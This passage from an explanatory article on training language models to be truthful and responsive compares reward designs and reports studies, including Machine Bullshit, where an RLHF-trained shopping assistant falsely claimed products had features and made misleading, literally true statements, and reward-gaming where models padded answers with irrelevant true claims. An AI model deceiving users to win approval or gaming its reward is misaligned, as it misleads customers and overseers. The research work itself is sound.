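| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made answers more accurate but worse overall, and adding a reward for detail made them worse still, because the models filled their answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose a version without the reward for detail as their main model.

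The models trained on precision alone did not write shorter answers, probably because the "+ 1" in the first term favours longer answers even when λ is 0.

For short questions, that is a flaw, and the relevance term may be too weak to correct it. The reply "The Matterhorn is 4,478 metres tall" would score 0.6, with 1/2 for its one claim and 0.1 for relevance. An essay of 30 true claims about the Alps that never gives the height would score 30/31, or 0.97. The relevance weight would have to be above 0.47 for the direct answer to score higher.

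The third term is also broader than its name suggests, because the judge compares overall quality and can reward style or what it rates as factually accurate, as well as relevance. Automated systems produced all of the scores in this study, and no human checked them.

Speed used to be an obstacle to this approach. The standard version of VeriScore, the tool that counts the claims, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut that to less than five seconds by checking the claims in parallel, using 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

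### Making truth a condition

In a weighted sum, enough relevance or detail can make up for a false claim. A developer can prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that contains a false claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with two others on Qwen3-8B. The last column gives a model's estimate of how often people would prefer Qwen3-8B's answers to those of a reference model.

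| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| An AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| 1 if nothing is contradicted, otherwise 0 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and hardly lowered the win rate. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of responses, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

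It is surprising that the model answered anything at all, because "I don't know" always earns 1 under this reward, and so does a true remark about the Matterhorn's location. The reason is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model gives each answer y the probability

P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

Right answers and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives the right height 30% of the time, a wrong height 60% and "I don't know" 10%. If β is small, the ideal model almost never gives a wrong height. It gives the right height about 75% of the time and says "I don't know" about 25%.

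Responsiveness therefore comes from the starting model, not the reward. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model began writing short, uninformative answers, the failure one would expect from rewarding truth alone.

Separate labels let a developer reward responsiveness directly. For a short question, the developer can give a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention some value c in between. A guess then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if its chance of being right is greater than c, so c acts as the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. The all-or-nothing reward is the case c = 1. A true answer to a different question should get less than c, or the model will learn to change the subject instead of abstaining.

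Requiring the whole answer to be true also penalizes long answers harshly. An answer that gives the right height but the wrong date for the first ascent gets 0, the same as one that gives the wrong height. A better rule would give 0 for an error only if it is in the claim that answers the question or could cause harm, and would subtract a smaller amount for other errors.

### Correcting the preference labels

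Developers can instead keep their preference labels and correct the ones that reward false answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The adapted method swaps the winner and the loser if the label favours a false answer over a true one. It also strengthens the training signal from pairs in which only one answer is true.

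In their example, annotators asked about the capital of Australia may prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra". Swapping that label so that the true answer is preferred clearly helps. But a rule based only on truth would also favor an answer that correctly gives the Matterhorn's location over one that gives the wrong height, even when the question was about height. A model that learned from many such pairs could become evasive. If the answers were also labeled for responsiveness, a developer could swap the preference automatically when the true answer is at least as responsive, and choose a separate rule for the crossed pairs, where the true answer is less responsive.

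The method reduced the share of answers with noticeable factual errors from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B. The error rate fell in six of seven cases, but rose from 9.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the truth labels for training and the final scores, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as true, whether or not they are. However, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy also rose from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, an outside test, which suggests that some of the improvement is real.

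### Does preference training make models less truthful?

Researchers have reported both harm and improvement from training on preferences or general approval.

| Study | What the training rewarded | Effect on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Crowdworkers' choices | Text free of factual errors rose from 75% to 78% |
| Liang and colleagues | Users' immediate satisfaction | False or unfounded claims rose by 56 to 64 percentage points |
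| Chen, Asai and colleagues | An AI judge's rating of overall quality | False claims in long answers rose from 62% to 65%, and wrong short answers fell from 61% to 58% |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Labels from people and models (standard DPO) | Error rate rose in five of seven models and fell in two |

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest harm. The title is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the experiment, an AI shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b advised customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. Customers could see only the price, while the assistant had whatever product information was available. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

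| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the products. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

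index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index measures indifference to truth, so a model scores near 0 if its claims consistently match its beliefs or consistently contradict them. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model's estimates remained fairly good, but its claims depended on them less. Changing the reward might fix this, but giving the model more knowledge would not.

After RLHF, the model also made more statements that were literally true but misleading, and they harmed customers more. Such a statement lowered the value of a customer's purchase by 0.49 on the study's scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards. These figures are less certain, because an AI model identified the misleading statements and people often disagreed about the categories. A checker that tests only literal truth would miss these statements, so an automated truth reward also needs to cover obvious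 implications.

The shopping task is an extreme case, because the same kinds of misleading language became only 4 to 10 percentage points more common on two broader sets of prompts. Chaduvula and colleagues' dataset also contained errors that a model had inserted, so its effect on standard DPO may not carry over to ordinary labels.

The first two studies may differ largely because of what their judges could check. The crowdworkers whose choices improved accuracy had the relevant documents, but the shoppers could not see whether a product had the feature. Other results fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people working under a time limit, while Liu and colleagues found that RLHF versions were more truthful in the mushroom game. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so a direct test would be to train the same model twice,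 once on labels from raters who have the evidence and once on labels from raters who don't.

### Testing reward models on each quality

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on six abilities, two of which are close to truthfulness and responsiveness. Each question in these two sets has four answers, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%.

The Factuality set has 475 questions. The researchers told models to insert subtle errors into some of the answers, and kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For the 495 questions in the Focus set, they made off-topic answers using LLMBar's method, in which a language model slightly alters each question.

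| Model | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | 87.2% | 96.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 84.1% |

All 21 models in the published ranking did better on Focus than on Factuality. That fits the idea that responsiveness is easier to see than truth, but subtler changes to the questions would have made the Focus set harder.

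Newer models have superseded the ones in this table, but the benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports judges' results on Factuality and Focus separately. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the benchmark alongside PPE, which separately tests agreement with people's preferences and recognition of correct answers.

A developer can measure how a reward model weighs truthfulness against responsiveness by scoring the Matterhorn answers directly. The two sets don't measure this, because a model could get every question right with any trade-off weight. Suppose a reward model gives the right height 3.0, the wrong height 2.5 and the true location 0.8. Then w_T = 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 and w_R = 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the trade-off weight is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so each answer needs to be scored only once, whereas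 human preferences require hundreds of judgments per pair. The developer still needs many questions, because the model may be accurate about the height of the Matterhorn but not about that of a lesser-known mountain.

The developer should also score "I don't know". A guess pays if its chance of being right is above

(score of "I don't know" − score of the wrong answer) / (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

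If "I don't know" scores 1.0 in this example, the result is negative, so the reward model encourages guessing at any level of confidence.

### Testing AI judges against people

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 such judges with the separate human verdicts in PRIMEAPE. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies each of the three possible verdicts (A, B and tie), so a judge can't score well by calling everything a tie.

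| Judge | Relevance | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| Always choosing the most common verdict | 23.0 | 29.4 |

All 12 judges agreed with people more on relevance than on truthfulness, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on truthfulness than a rule that always gives the most common verdict. Newer models have replaced these judges, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

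Asking the judges about each criterion separately made almost no difference on its own, but also requiring a written reason before each verdict lowered agreement on truthfulness by 4.6 points, more than on any other criterion. Combining several judges helped only to a limited extent because they shared many errors. When one of the best five judges disagreed with the human verdict, another of the five also disagreed with it in 69% of cases.

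A low score on truthfulness doesn't always mean that the judge was wrong. If the human rater missed an error and recorded a tie, a judge that caught the error loses credit. **Developers should therefore score judgments of truth against checked facts, and judgments of responsiveness against people's verdicts.**

### Reporting the results

A report on a language model should give both scores and the rule that combines them. For 1,000 short questions, it might read:

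Of 1,000 answers, 900 were responsive, and 720 of those were true. Another 80 were abstentions, and the remaining 20 answered a different question. The scoring rule gives 1 point for a true responsive answer, 0.75 for an abstention, and 0 for anything else. The combined score, averaged over all the answers, is 0.78.

A reader who thinks that abstentions deserve nothing can recalculate the score as 0.72. With only the combined score, that would be impossible.

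For a reward model or a judge, the report should also state what share of the test pairs were crossed and give the accuracy on those pairs separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pairs are crossed and the developer's rule puts truth first.

| Reward model | Correct on 900 ordinary pairs | Correct on 100 crossed pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 855 (95%) | 20 (20%) | 87.5% |
| Second | 792 (88%) | 83 (83%) | 87.5% |

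Overall accuracy is the same, but the first reward model scores the false answer higher in 80 of the 100 crossed pairs. A language model trained on its scores would learn to give a wrong height rather than answer "I don't know".
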